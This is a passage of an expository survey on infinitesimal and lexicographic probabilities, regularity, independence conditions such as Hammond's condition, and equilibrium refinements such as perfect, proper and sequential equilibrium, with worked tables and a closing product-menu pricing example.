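This has an odd consequence for choices. Suppose state 1 has probability 1/3 − ε, state 2 has 1/3 + ε, and the remaining states have 1/6, 1/12, 1/24 and so on, which add up to 1/3. A bet on state 1 is then better than the same bet on any finite number of the remaining states, but worse than a bet on all of them. Halpern notes that lists can produce the same reversal, so avoiding infinitesimals doesn't prevent it.

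### Probabilities as limits and as power series

In *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018) defend a theory of infinitesimal probability that Brickhill and Horsten connect to Popper functions and lists. In this theory, the probability of an event is a kind of limit of its share in larger and larger finite samples of states. An ultrafilter fixes the limit by specifying which collections of samples count as "almost all" of them. For any collection, it selects either that collection or everything outside it.

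Each state also has a positive real weight, so the odds between two single states are always real and positive. This seems to prevent the theory from describing our coin, where heads is infinitely more probable than the edge. Brickhill and Horsten solve this by replacing each outcome with infinitely many points. They then use only samples in which outcomes on the same level have equally many points, and each outcome has more points than the square of the number for any outcome on a later level. If a sample has 100 points for the worn edge, it must have more than 10,000 for heads. As the samples grow, the edge's share of the points becomes infinitesimal. They use this method to prove that every Popper function is infinitesimally close to some probability in the theory.

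They also prove that, when all weights are equal, we can compare these probabilities in dictionary order. We approximate a probability by its largest term, approximate the remainder by a smaller term, and continue, through infinitely many steps if necessary. The larger of two probabilities is the one with the larger term at the first place they differ.

On this basis Brickhill and Horsten call Popper functions, their infinitesimal probabilities and lexicographic probabilities "in a good sense interchangeable". This does not conflict with Halpern's counterexamples, because the terms of an infinitesimal probability need not come from a list of distributions. In a fair lottery where each ticket has probability ε, the probability that the winner is not one of three given tickets is 1 − 3ε. Its coefficients are 1 and −3, and −3 can't be a probability in a second distribution. So the probabilities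 of events always have a dictionary order, but a person with these beliefs may have no ranked list of hypotheses.

Pedersen and Alexander obtain a similar representation from preferences over gambles, on any set of states and even if gains and losses are unlimited. Their standard of coherence is modelled on Bruno de Finetti's. In one version, preferences are coherent if no finite set of exchanges that a person is willing to make would leave her with something weakly dominated by what she gave up. They prove that any coherent preferences extend to a complete and coherent ranking of all gambles.

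We can always represent this ranking by expected values that are power series, such as 3 + 2ε − ε². The exponents need not be whole numbers, but every part of a series must have a first term, so that we can compare two series at the first place where they differ. We can therefore represent any ranking of single states by likelihood numerically, even if it requires more distinct probabilities than there are real numbers.

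### Should every possibility have a positive probability?

A probability is regular if it assigns zero only to impossible events. Cromwell's rule requires ordinary probabilities to be regular, but they can't be when there are uncountably many states. Allowing infinitesimal values makes regularity possible even then. The philosopher Matthew Parker lists Rudolf Carnap, de Finetti and David Lewis among the many authors who have suggested that probabilities should be regular.

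Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that regularity fails even if probabilities can be infinitesimal. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once a second forever. Let A be the event that every toss lands heads, and B the event that every toss after the first lands heads.

1. A happens if the first toss lands heads and B happens. The tosses are independent, so P(A) = P(B)/2.
2. A and B are both endless runs of heads with a fair coin, and B merely starts one second later. So P(A) = P(B).
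3. Therefore P(A) = P(A)/2, which is true only if P(A) = 0.

The last step also holds for infinitesimals, since half of a positive infinitesimal is a smaller one. An endless run of heads therefore has probability zero even though it is possible, so the probability isn't regular.

A defender of regularity has to reject the second step. Benci and colleagues combine regularity with what they call perfect additivity, which lets them calculate the probability of any event from the probabilities of its outcomes, however many there are. In a regular theory, an event must be more probable than any smaller event it contains. B contains A, along with the case where only the first toss lands tails, so A and B can't be equally probable. This reply is consistent, but it means that starting the run one second later doubles its probability. Parker regards denying the symmetry as a serious drawback.

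The same conflict arises for a spinner that is equally likely to stop at any angle. We can mark a point on the circle, then the points one radian further on, two radians further on, and so on forever. No two of these points coincide. If we rotate the set by one radian, we get the same set without its first point. So if rotation doesn't change probabilities, the first point must have probability zero.

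Avoiding infinitesimals does not help a tie-breaker here. A bet on B weakly dominates the same bet on A, so anyone who insists on admissible choices must prefer the bet on B and can't treat the two endless runs of heads alike. This is easier for the updater, who can give both A and B probability zero and still give A probability 1/2 given B. Williamson's argument therefore counts against combining admissibility with this kind of symmetry, whatever kind of numbers we use for probabilities.

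In *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, Easwaran argues that the case for infinitesimal degrees of belief rests on two mistakes. The first is the "numerical fallacy", the assumption that a theory can distinguish two events only by giving them different numbers. An endless run of heads and a contradiction may both have probability zero, but only the run of heads contains a possible outcome, and this difference is already in the mathematical model. The second is to overlook that the hyperreals, number systems that contain infinitesimals, have more distinctions than people's beliefs do.

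The fair lottery illustrates the second complaint. Whether each ticket has probability ε or 2ε, she makes the same comparisons between events, so it is hard to see what in her beliefs could make one value correct. Pruss (2018), in *Underdetermination of infinitesimal probabilities*, reports that Hájek raised this worry about arbitrariness tentatively and that Easwaran pressed it more firmly. Both argued that we have no way to specify a particular system of hyperreals. Pruss replies that we can specify one, but the core of the objection survives because he proves that any regular probability with infinitesimal values has a rival with different infinitesimals and all the same intuitive features.

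With finitely many states, this arbitrariness is harmless for choices, since Halpern's theorem lets us use any infinitesimal for ε. With infinitely many states, it can go further. Wenmackers and Horsten described a lottery on the whole numbers in which an ultrafilter determines all the probabilities, and argued that choosing another ultrafilter would change them only infinitesimally. In their example, the odd tickets among the first n make up exactly half if n is even and slightly more than half if n is odd, so the probability of drawing an odd ticket is either 1/2 or infinitesimally more, depending on the ultrafilter.

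Kremer (2014), in *Indeterminacy of fair infinite lotteries*, objects that other sets are far less determinate. For example, tickets with an odd number of digits make up 909 of the first 999 tickets but only 909 of the first 9,999, and their share keeps swinging between about 10/11 and 1/11 as more tickets are counted. Such a ticket is very likely to win under one ultrafilter and very unlikely to win under another, and the fairness of the lottery gives no reason to prefer either ultrafilter.

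## Independence between uncertain quantities

An observer watches two coins and thinks that how one lands has no bearing on how the other does. Ordinary probability theory can express this in two ways. She can multiply,

P(a and b) = P(a) · P(b)

where a is a result for the first coin and b a result for the second. Or she can keep her belief about the first coin when she learns b, so that P(a | b) = P(a). Dividing the first equation by P(b) gives the second.

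The product rule, P(a and b) = P(a)P(b), doesn't constrain beliefs about a after learning b if P(b) is zero, because we can't divide by P(b). Suppose a person gives heads and tails probability 1/2 each on two coins, and the second coin lands on its edge. The product rule required only that "heads on the first coin and edge on the second" have probability 1/2 × 0 = 0. She can now give heads on the first coin any probability, even 9/10, without breaking the rule. Battigalli and Veronesi use an example of this kind to show why the product rule is too weak for beliefs after surprises.

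Independence can also fail to be mutual. In an example from Halpern, an agent considers two coins, each with an infinitesimal probability ε of landing on its edge, whatever the other does. If she learns that the first coin landed on its edge, the probability that both did rises from ε² to ε, which still rounds to zero. But if she learns that both landed on their edges, the probability that the first did rises from ε to 1. Fitelson and Hajek (2014) argue in *Declarations of independence* that much of the conventional wisdom about independence needs rethinking once we take conditional probability as basic.

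### Three definitions

Blume and colleagues compare three definitions of independence. They state two of them using infinitesimal probabilities, because a single distribution is easier to multiply than a list of distributions. Let p(i, j) be the probability that the first coin gives result i and the second gives result j, and suppose that every pair has a positive, possibly infinitesimal, probability.

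1. p is a product measure if p(i, j) = q(i) · r(j) for some probabilities q and r, which can also be infinitesimal.
2. Her preferences satisfy the stochastic independence axiom if learning how one coin landed never changes her ranking of acts that depend only on the other.
3. p is an approximate product measure if p(i, j) and q(i) · r(j) never differ by more than an infinitesimal.

With real-valued probabilities, the three definitions are equivalent. With infinitesimals, each implies the next, but not the other way round.

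The first implies the second. If p is a product measure, then once she learns that the first coin gave result i, her probability for result j on the second coin is r(j), whatever i was. She therefore ranks bets on the second coin the same way after every i.

The second implies the third because her choices determine the first level of her beliefs. Her bets on the second coin, given result i on the first, therefore determine the real numbers closest to her conditional probabilities p(j | i). If she bets the same way after every i, these real numbers don't depend on i, and we can call them r(j). Then p(i, j) = p(i) · p(j | i), which differs from p(i) · r(j) by at most an infinitesimal.

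### Myerson's table

The axiom does not imply that p is a product measure. Blume and colleagues credit the counterexample to Roger Myerson. We can read it as a table for two coins that can each land on a face, on the edge or on a marked spot:

| | Second: face | Second: edge | Second: spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: face | 1 − 2ε − 4ε² − 2ε³ − ε⁴ | ε | 2ε² |
| First: edge | ε | ε² | ε³ |
| First: spot | ε² | ε³ | ε⁴ |

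In every row, a face is infinitely more likely than the edge, and the edge is infinitely more likely than a spot. So whatever she learns about the first coin, she compares bets on the second first by what they pay on a face, then on the edge, then on a spot. The 2 in the top right corner does not change this order. The same is true of the columns, so her preferences satisfy the axiom.

If p were a product measure, this equation would hold:

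p(face, edge) · p(edge, spot) · p(spot, face) = p(edge, face) · p(spot, edge) · p(face, spot)

Both sides would multiply the same six numbers, one for each result of each coin. But in the table the left side is ε · ε³ · ε² = ε⁶, and the right side is ε · ε³ · 2ε² = 2ε⁶.

Choosing different infinitesimals doesn't help. She values a dollar on "face, edge" and a dollar on "edge, face" equally, and likewise a dollar on "edge, spot" and a dollar on "spot, edge". Yet she prefers a dollar on "face, spot" to $1.50 on "spot, face". Any infinitesimal probability that represents these choices must give the two outcomes in each of the first two pairs probabilities whose ratio rounds to 1, and must make "spot, face" about half as probable as "face, spot". The left side of the equation is then about half the right side, so no product measure represents her preferences.

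This dependence is hard to see because it never affects a bet on one coin alone. It appears only when she compares two outcomes for the pair of coins.

### A product only after rounding

Blume and colleagues' second counterexample needs only heads and tails. Here δ is infinitely smaller than ε (it could be ε², for instance):

| | Second: heads | Second: tails |
|---|---|---|
| First: heads | 1/4 + δ | 1/4 + ε |
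| First: tails | 1/4 − δ | 1/4 − ε |

Every entry rounds to 1/4, so this is an approximate product measure for two fair coins. But if the first coin lands heads, she would rather have a dollar on tails for the second coin, and if it lands tails, she would rather have the dollar on heads. Her preferences therefore violate the axiom. The violation is in only one direction, because she slightly favours heads for the first coin however the second coin lands.

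A measure can be approximately a product and still have much stronger dependence than this. Suppose both coins land on a face with probability 1 − ε − 2ε³, both land on their edges with probability ε, and the other two combinations have probability ε³ each. These probabilities are within an infinitesimal of a product measure that makes two faces certain. Yet if she sees one coin on its edge, she becomes almost certain that the other is too. Halpern notes that a condition of this kind holds automatically for any two events if one of them has infinitesimal probability, so we can't use it to tell whether a surprise about one quantity changes beliefs about another.

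### Dependence that appears after a second surprise

*Independence on relative probability spaces and consistent assessments in game trees* (Kohlberg and Reny, 1997) defines a weak and a strong form of independence for beliefs that compare the likelihood of any two events, even events with probability zero. Under weak independence, as Halpern restates it, learning the exact result of one of two coin tosses changes the probability of any result for the other by at most an infinitesimal.

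Halpern gives an example that satisfies this definition but still seems to involve dependence. Here the first coin has a sound and a worn part to its edge:

| | Second: face | Second: edge |
|---|---|---|
| First: face | 1 − 3ε − 3ε² | ε |
| First: sound edge | ε | ε² |
| First: worn edge | ε | 2ε² |

The first coin is almost certainly on a face, however the second lands. But suppose she learns how the second coin landed, and then that the first is on its edge. She thinks the two parts of that edge are equally likely if the second coin is on a face, but that the worn part is twice as likely as the sound part if the second coin is on its edge.

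Halpern's approximate independence excludes this. It requires her rounded beliefs about one coin to stay the same when she learns something about the other, whatever else she already knows about each of them. For conditional probability systems, Hammond had proposed essentially the same condition,

P(A | B and C) = P(A | B and D)

where A and B are about one coin, and C and D are about the other. The condition applies even if all the evidence had probability zero.

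Battigalli and Veronesi prove that someone who breaks ties with a disjoint list satisfies the stochastic independence axiom if and only if her beliefs satisfy Hammond's condition. For an updater, the axiom is too weak, which they show with the same numbers as in Halpern's table, written as a list. The updater is certain that the first coin is on a face, whichever way the second landed, so her ranking of bets on the first coin doesn't change. The tie-breaker's ranking does change, because she prefers a dollar on the worn part to a dollar on the sound part only if the second coin is on its edge. To get Hammond's condition for an updater, they have to extend the axiom to her choices after further evidence.

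### Strong independence and repeated tosses

Myerson's table satisfies even Hammond's condition, but Kohlberg and Reny's strong independence rules it out. Strong independence requires a sequence of ordinary distributions that approaches her beliefs, as Siniscalchi's perturbations do, with the two coins independent in every distribution. Every distribution in such a sequence satisfies the equation with six numbers, so the limit can't make "face, spot" twice as probable as "spot, face" while the other two pairs remain equal.

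*Strategic Independence and Perfect Bayesian Equilibria* (Battigalli, 1996) presents Kohlberg and Reny's own counterexample in detail. It ranks nine combinations of two players' moves so that each is infinitely more likely than the next. Three of the combinations are each paired with one that is infinitely less likely, but under any product measure the product of the three probabilities would equal the product of their partners' probabilities.

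Sequences of distributions are a rather technical way to define independence, and Kohlberg and Reny's main theorem replaces them with a more intuitive condition. Imagine that someone tosses the two coins three times under identical conditions, and compare two possible records:

| | First toss | Second toss | Third toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record A | face, edge | edge, spot | spot, face |
| Record B | edge, face | spot, edge | face, spot |

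In both records, each coin lands once on a face, once on its edge and once on a spot, and only the order differs. If the order of each coin's results doesn't matter, the two records must be equally probable. But if the three tosses are independent of each other, record A is half as probable as record B under Myerson's table, because the first two tosses are equally probable in both records and the third is half as probable in A.

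By the theorem, beliefs are strongly independent exactly when they pass this kind of test for every number of repetitions. They pass if we can extend them to that many tosses, independent of each other, so that shuffling one coin's results among the tosses never changes a probability.

Halpern translates these definitions into infinitesimal probabilities, which makes them easier to compare:

| Notion | What it requires |
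|---|---|
| Strong independence of Blume and colleagues | Some product measure represents the same preferences |
| Strong independence of Kohlberg and Reny | Some product measure has the same conditional probabilities after rounding |
| Approximate independence | Learning about one quantity never changes rounded beliefs about the other, whatever else she knows about each |
| Weak independence of Kohlberg and Reny | The same, but only for learning the exact value of one quantity, with no other evidence |

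The first two notions differ because rounding can hide a preference. The table with δ and ε rounds to two fair, independent coins, so its conditional probabilities are strongly independent in Kohlberg and Reny's sense, even though her bets on the second coin depend on how the first one lands.

The word "some" is also necessary. Suppose each coin lands on its edge with probability ε. The probability that both do could be ε² or ε³ without affecting any choice, since both numbers are infinitely smaller than ε, but only ε² makes p a product measure. If the definition required one particular p to be a product, independence would depend on a difference that can't be detected from choices between bets.

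Blume and colleagues also describe their strong independence without infinitesimals. They mix the levels of the list into a sequence of ordinary distributions that put less and less weight on the later levels, and require the quantities to be independent in each distribution. They say it is straightforward to show that the two descriptions are equivalent. Halpern could prove this only for number systems that share all the elementary properties of the real numbers, and left the general case open.

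### When one opponent does something unexpected

In a game with three or more players, these definitions determine what a player may conclude about one opponent when another does something unexpected. Suppose Carol has lent money to Ann and Bob and is certain that both will repay her. Bob doesn't. If Carol's beliefs satisfy Hammond's condition, she remains certain that Ann will repay. The ordinary product rule would let her believe anything about Ann.

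Carol might change her mind because Bob's default may show that she misunderstood the situation. Perhaps both borrowers work for a firm that has just closed. David Kreps and Garey Ramey argued in 1987 for considering every form of correlation, "depending on the context". Battigalli finds their argument for expecting correlated moves after a surprise "quite convincing", and defends independence only as a useful benchmark. Blume and colleagues likewise suggest that the difference between their first two definitions is a reason to study solution concepts weaker than the standard ones, which assume a true product measure.

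On the other side, Ann and Bob decide separately. If Bob doesn't know what Ann will do, his decision can't pass on that information. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole's theory of reasonable beliefs in games includes a similar principle, that a player's action can't signal information the player didn't have. A theorist can also add the firm's closure to the description of the game. Ann's and Bob's decisions are then independent given whether the firm has closed, and Carol changes her mind about Ann because she has learned something about the firm. This seems the better way to model the loans if Carol had thought of the closure beforehand, but it doesn't help if she hadn't.

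Kreps and Ramey's second argument is about independence itself. Suppose Carol learns only that at least one payment is missing. She treats the borrowers alike, so she gives probability 1/2 each to "only Ann defaulted" and "only Bob defaulted", and zero to "both". Her beliefs about the two are now correlated, since hearing that Bob paid would make her certain that Ann didn't. No ordinary product distribution gives these beliefs, because one that gives each borrower's default a positive probability also gives "both" a positive probability. Kreps and Ramey concluded that players with such beliefs no longer treat their opponents' strategies as independent.

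Battigalli replies that these beliefs follow from independence. If each borrower defaults with probability ε, independently of the other, then given at least one default the probability of two is

ε² / (2ε − ε²) = ε / (2 − ε)

which rounds to zero, and each borrower is equally likely to be the only one who defaulted. The correlation comes from the evidence, which is about both borrowers at once. If we insisted that Carol's new beliefs come from an ordinary product distribution, while keeping Hammond's condition, she would have to be certain that Ann alone defaulted or certain that Bob alone did, with nothing to favour either. This reply seems right, but it doesn't touch the case of the firm that closed, where Carol has reason to doubt that the borrowers were independent at all.

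Hillas and Kohlberg defend strong independence with Kohlberg and Reny's theorem about repetitions. They find strong independence natural if the players are so sure of how the game will go that seeing what happened in an identical situation wouldn't affect their assessment. This assumption is demanding, because a lender who had watched Bob default in an identical situation would probably worry about lending to Bob again, and perhaps to Ann.

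For many games, it makes no difference whether we require strong independence or only Hammond's condition. In a game with "observable deviators", a player who sees something unexpected can always tell which opponents departed from the expected play. Battigalli proves that in such games the two conditions allow the same beliefs at every point where a player has to move. All evidence then consists of separate facts about each opponent, and Hammond's condition already implies that Carol multiplies her conditional beliefs about Ann and Bob given such evidence. The extra dependence in Myerson's table would matter only if a player learned something like "one of the coins is on a spot and the other is on a face", without learning which coin is which.

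Every two-player game has observable deviators, because each player has only one opponent who could have done something unexpected. In their companion paper, Blume and colleagues therefore treat two-player games separately and need further assumptions about the players' lists only when there are more than two players.

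## Equilibrium and unexpected moves in games

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. This condition lets through some odd outcomes. Suppose Ann chooses a row and Bob chooses a column at the same time, with these payoffs in dollars (Ann's first):

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

"Top, Left" and "Bottom, Right" are both Nash equilibria. Top weakly dominates Bottom, but if Ann is certain that Bob will choose Right, she gets nothing whatever she does, so she has no reason to leave Bottom.

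Blume (1986), in *Lexicographic Refinements of Nash Equilibrium*, uses a game of this kind to explain what is wrong with the second equilibrium. At her first level, μ0, Ann is certain of Right, so Top and Bottom tie. If her second level, μ1, gives Left any positive probability, it breaks the tie in favour of Top.

The second level matters only when μ0 leaves a tie. Suppose Ann loses a cent if she chooses Top while Bob chooses Right, and Bob loses a cent if he chooses Left while Ann chooses Bottom. Then μ0 alone makes Ann prefer Bottom, and "Bottom, Right" survives however small the loss is. If she instead gave Left a fixed positive probability, she would switch to Top once the loss was small enough.

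### Adding lists to Nash equilibrium

In their companion paper, Blume and colleagues define a lexicographic Nash equilibrium. It consists of a strategy for each player, possibly a random one, and a list for each player that ranks distributions over what the others will do. It must meet two conditions:

- The first level of each player's list matches the strategies that the others actually use.
- If a player's first level gives some move by an opponent positive probability, that move is best for the opponent under the opponent's own list, with lower levels breaking ties.

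This definition allows exactly the same strategies as Nash equilibrium. A move that is best under a whole list must be best at the list's first level, and any Nash equilibrium meets both conditions if we give each player a one-level list. The definition becomes useful once we restrict the lower levels.

Reinhard Selten's perfect equilibrium, from 1975, allows for players who might make moves by mistake. Each player's strategy must be a best reply to every member of a sequence of strategies that give all moves positive probability and approach the equilibrium. Blume and colleagues prove that, with two players, requiring each list to give every move of the opponent positive probability at some level yields exactly the perfect equilibria. To build such a list for Ann, we can take Bob's equilibrium strategy as μ0 and one of the strategies in his sequence as μ1, since her strategy is a best reply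 to both. "Bottom, Right" is not perfect because Ann's list must give Left positive probability at some level.

Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium, from 1978, also requires costly mistakes to be much rarer than cheap ones. For lists, this means that if Bob strictly prefers one of his moves to another, Ann must consider the better move infinitely more likely. Blume and colleagues illustrate the difference with this game:

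| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Middle | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Bottom | 0, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

The game's three Nash equilibria are "Top, Left", "Middle, Centre" and "Bottom, Right". "Top, Left" is not perfect, because Middle weakly dominates Top. In "Middle, Centre", Ann is certain of Centre, so Middle and Bottom are equally good for her. If her second level is Left and her third is Right, she prefers Middle. Bob can reason in the same way, so this equilibrium is perfect.

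This equilibrium isn't proper, however. When Ann plays Middle, Bob gets 2 from Right and only 1 from Left, so Left is the worse mistake. Ann must therefore put Right on an earlier level than Left, and then she prefers Bottom. The only proper equilibrium is "Bottom, Right".

Myerson's requirement is plausible if people take more care when more is at stake, but less plausible for someone who might press the wrong button by accident.

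Some equilibria need lists whose levels overlap. In matching pennies, Ann and Bob each show heads or tails. Ann wins a dollar from Bob if the coins match and loses one to him if they don't. Suppose Bob also has a third move, which always costs him $2 and gives Ann $2 if she shows heads and nothing if she shows tails. In the only equilibrium, both players show heads or tails with equal probability.

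Ann's list must include the third move. If μ1 gave that move probability 1, she would strictly prefer heads, and the equilibrium would fail. But if μ1 gives probability 1/2 to the third move and 1/2 to Bob's tails, heads and tails are each worth 50 cents to her at that level, so she stays indifferent. Blume and colleagues use a similar game to argue that disjoint lists are not enough. However, giving Bob a duplicate of tails would remove the overlap, as Heads* did for the coin.

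### Turning small mistakes into levels

Selten described sequences of small mistakes, while Blume and colleagues describe ranked beliefs. They connect the two by mixing the levels of a list inside one another. For three levels the mixture is

(1 − r₁)μ0 + r₁[(1 − r₂)μ1 + r₂μ2]

where r₁ and r₂ lie strictly between 0 and 1. As both shrink towards zero, the weight on each level becomes negligible compared with the weight on the level before it. For any finite set of acts, Blume and colleagues prove that some sequence of these mixtures ranks the acts exactly as the list does.

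They also show how to turn a sequence of mistakes back into a list. Suppose Bob means to play Centre, but plays Left with probability 1/n and Right with probability 1/n².

1. As n grows, his strategy approaches certainty of Centre. This is μ0.
2. Remove as much of μ0 from his strategy as possible without making any probability negative. This leaves 1/n for Left and 1/n² for Right, which we rescale to n/(n + 1) and 1/(n + 1).
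3. As n grows, the rescaled remainder approaches certainty of Left. This is μ1.
4. Remove μ1 from the remainder in the same way. Only Right is left, so it is μ2.

The weights r₁ = (n + 1)/n² and r₂ = 1/(n + 1) both go to zero as n grows. With these mistakes, Ann gets 1/n − 1/n² more from Middle than from Bottom. This difference is positive for every n above 1, so her choice agrees with the list.

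The remainders might not converge in general, but with finitely many moves we can always choose a subsequence along which they do. Each round removes at least one move, so the procedure ends. In finite games, we can therefore describe a perfect equilibrium in terms of either trembling hands or players' beliefs. Under the second interpretation, Ann can reject a dominated move without assigning any particular probability to Bob making a mistake.

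### Why a third player changes the theorem

With three players, lists that cover every move are no longer enough for a perfect equilibrium. Suppose Carol is certain that Ann and Bob will follow their usual strategies. She can take a gamble that pays her $1 if both deviate, costs her $1 if exactly one does, and pays nothing if neither does. If she declines, she gets nothing.

Neither choice weakly dominates the other. If Carol's second-level hypothesis is that Ann and Bob both deviate, she takes the gamble. But Selten's players tremble independently, so if Ann and Bob deviate with small probabilities a and b, the chance that both do is ab, far less than the chance that just one does. Carol then declines, so taking the gamble can't be part of a perfect equilibrium.

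Blume and colleagues therefore add two conditions for games with more than two players. All the players' lists must come from one common list over everybody's moves, so that any two players agree about a third, and this common list must satisfy strong independence. Without these conditions, lists that cover every move give the Nash equilibria in which nobody uses a weakly dominated strategy. The stochastic independence axiom can't replace strong independence, because they can turn Myerson's table of nine probabilities into a game with an equilibrium that satisfies the axiom but isn't proper.

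Govindan and Klumpp (2002), in *Perfect equilibrium and lexicographic beliefs*, object that this characterisation gives no finite procedure for checking whether a common list comes from independent mistakes. They start with a separate list for each player and combine the lists by adding level numbers. If Ann and Bob each have two levels, the usual strategy and a deviation, Carol's combined list is:

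| Level | What Carol believes |
|---|---|
| μ0 | Both follow their usual strategies |
| μ1 | Ann alone deviates or Bob alone deviates, with probability 1/2 each |
| μ2 | Both deviate |

Govindan and Klumpp prove that every independent list is essentially equivalent to one built by their formula, so using equal weights at μ1 loses essentially no generality. They also prove that a bounded number of levels is always enough to identify a perfect equilibrium, with a bound that depends only on how many strategies the players have.

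This approach seems more natural, since we should be able to state a theory of how Ann might deviate without mentioning Bob. Surprisingly, although Ann and Bob deviate independently, their moves are correlated at μ1, because if one has deviated the other hasn't.

### Games played in stages

When players move one after another, a player may see a move she had ruled out and have to respond to it. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, therefore specify what each player would believe at every point where she might have to move. An information set is a collection of points in the game that the player who is about to move can't tell apart. A sequential equilibrium consists of strategies and beliefs that meet two conditions:

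- **Sequential rationality.** At every information set, the player's strategy for the rest of the game is best given her beliefs there.
- **Consistency.** The beliefs are the limit of those that Bayes' rule gives for some sequence of strategies that give every move positive probability and approach the equilibrium strategies.

*Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (2026) contrasts consistency with a weaker condition that requires Bayes' rule only at information sets the players reach with positive probability and leaves beliefs unrestricted everywhere else.

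A small game in Merotto and Wolitzky (2026), in *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, shows what consistency adds. Firms A and B decide at the same time whether to invest. Firm C sees what B did, but not what A did, and then makes the same decision. A firm that invests earns the number of firms investing minus 3/2, and a firm that stays out earns nothing. The part of the tree that matters is what C might face after B stays out:

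- A invests → B stays out → C earns 1/2 by investing
- A stays out → B stays out → C loses 1/2 by investing

These two paths lead to the same information set, so C should invest if C thinks the probability that A invested is at least 1/2.

Suppose that all three firms invest in equilibrium, but C sees B stay out. On Kreps and Wilson's interpretation, C turns to its second most likely hypothesis. But that hypothesis could be that B alone stayed out, or that something kept both A and B out.

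Consistency settles the question. If A and B each stay out by mistake with probability ε, independently, then given that B stayed out, A invested with probability

(1 − ε)ε / ε = 1 − ε

This approaches 1, so C must be certain that A invested, and it invests too. If instead both firms stay out with probability ε because of a common shock, and B alone stays out with probability ε², the probability that A invested is

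ε² / (ε + ε²) = ε / (1 + ε)

This approaches 0, so C stays out. Kreps and Wilson's condition excludes this belief because their players make separate mistakes.

Like the updater in earlier examples, a player in a sequential equilibrium uses her lower levels only after a surprise. In the two-by-two game, Ann and Bob move at the same time, so neither can be surprised before choosing. "Bottom, Right" is therefore a sequential equilibrium even though it isn't a perfect equilibrium.

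Blume gives an example with a single decision-maker. At her first level, she is certain of a state in which every plan has a payoff of 1. At her second level, stopping at once is worth 10/3, and the best plan that begins by continuing is worth 8/3. Sequential rationality allows her to continue, because she doesn't consult the second level until she learns that the first was wrong. If she used the second level to break ties from the start, she would stop at once.

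These differences depend on exact ties. Battigalli credits Kreps and Wilson with showing that, for almost all payoffs, sequential equilibria correspond to perfect ones. In the two-by-two game, "Bottom, Right" becomes perfect if Ann would lose a cent by switching to Top alone and Bob would lose a cent by switching to Left alone. If they would each gain a cent instead, it stops being a Nash equilibrium. Ties are common in practice, though, because many games have moves that make no difference unless an opponent does something unexpected.

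### Is consistency the same as a conditional probability system?

Having a conditional probability system does not guarantee consistency in sequential equilibrium. Dominiak and colleagues omit this qualification when they write that Myerson showed the two to be equivalent. In the investment game, suppose C's list has "both invest" at μ0, "both stay out" at μ1, and the two cases where only one firm stays out at μ2. The list covers every case, so it generates a conditional probability system. But it makes C certain that A stayed out if B did, which is not consistent in Kreps and Wilson's sense.

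The positive distributions in Myerson's limit theorem can correlate the players' moves in any way. Kreps and Wilson start from a separate strategy for each player, so their distributions must be products. Battigalli, following Andrew McLennan, calls a conditional probability system fully consistent if it is a limit of such products, and proves that consistent beliefs are exactly those that come from a fully consistent system.

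The qualification makes little difference when a player has only one opponent. By Myerson's theorem, any conditional probability system for Ann's strategies is the limit of a sequence of positive distributions, and so is any system for Bob's. Multiplying the two sequences gives the products that Kreps and Wilson require. So in a two-player game, the equivalence holds for beliefs about each player taken separately. Battigalli's argument assumes that the players remember everything they have learned, and it leaves out chance moves for simplicity.

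With more players, the beliefs must also satisfy Hammond's condition, which is enough for consistency if the game has observable deviators. The investment game has observable deviators because C sees exactly what B did. In this game, the condition requires C to keep its first belief about A.

Checking consistency by hand can be hard, because we need to find a suitable sequence of strategies or show that none exists. *Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria* (2024) builds on Kohlberg and Reny's results to replace this search with a system of polynomial equations.

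Kreps and Wilson claimed that a single alternative hypothesis about the opponents' strategies could always account for consistent beliefs, but Kreps and Ramey (1987) showed in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* that this is false. The beliefs of the lender who knew only that at least one of her two borrowers had defaulted are a counterexample, because they are consistent but no pair of independent strategies produces them.

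A ranked list can represent this case, because a level can be any distribution over the borrowers' joint behaviour. The second level of Govindan and Klumpp's combined list has the form she needs. But this means that a level sometimes has to be a mixture of several hypotheses about how each opponent plays, rather than a single one.

Merotto and Wolitzky drop the independence requirement. In their equilibrium concept, players must be sequentially rational and their beliefs must come from a common conditional probability system over the ways the game can end. C may then believe that a shock kept both A and B out.

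They prove that we can describe such beliefs by giving each point in the game a rank and a positive probability. The rank is the number of the first theory under which the players might reach that point. At an information set, a player considers only the points with the lowest rank and compares their probabilities. For C, "both stay out" can have rank 1 and "only B stays out" rank 2, even though the first involves more deviations. Merotto and Wolitzky note that these ranked probabilities are equivalent to disjoint lists and easier to check than a conditional probability system, which needs a number for every pair of events.

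This concept is weaker than sequential equilibrium but still rules out equilibria that fail in some self-contained part of the game. Its disadvantage is that it allows C to have any belief about A after B stays out. Players can also attribute earlier deviations to a common shock, but they must expect everyone to follow the equilibrium from then on, even if the shock might still be having an effect.

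### A seller who ranks the possible buyers

Kambhampati applies these ideas to a designer who chooses a mechanism, such as a menu of products, without knowing how likely each type of participant is. We can treat this as a game against Nature, an opponent who picks the types and wants the designer to do badly. Kambhampati's three standards correspond to Nash, perfect and proper equilibrium in this game. A mechanism is robust if it is best under a list whose first level contains only its worst cases. It is perfectly robust if it is best under such a list that also covers every case, which is the test described earlier. It is properly robust if that list also puts worse cases on earlier levels, as in the route to leximin.

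The theory assumes finitely many cases and allows the designer to choose a mechanism at random.

Consider a seller who can make a product of any quality q at a cost of q²/2 dollars. Buyers value each unit of quality at $2, $3 or $4, and the seller can't tell them apart. Here are three menus, with the quality each buyer chooses, the price and the seller's profit (buyers settle ties in the seller's favour):

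| Buyer's value per unit | One product | Two products | Three products |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | quality 2 for $4, profit $2 | quality 2 for $4, profit $2 | quality 2 for $4, profit $2 |
| $3 | quality 2 for $4, profit $2 | quality 2 for $4, profit $2 | quality 3 for $7, profit $2.50 |
| $4 | quality 2 for $4, profit $2 | quality 4 for $12, profit $4 | quality 4 for $11, profit $3 |

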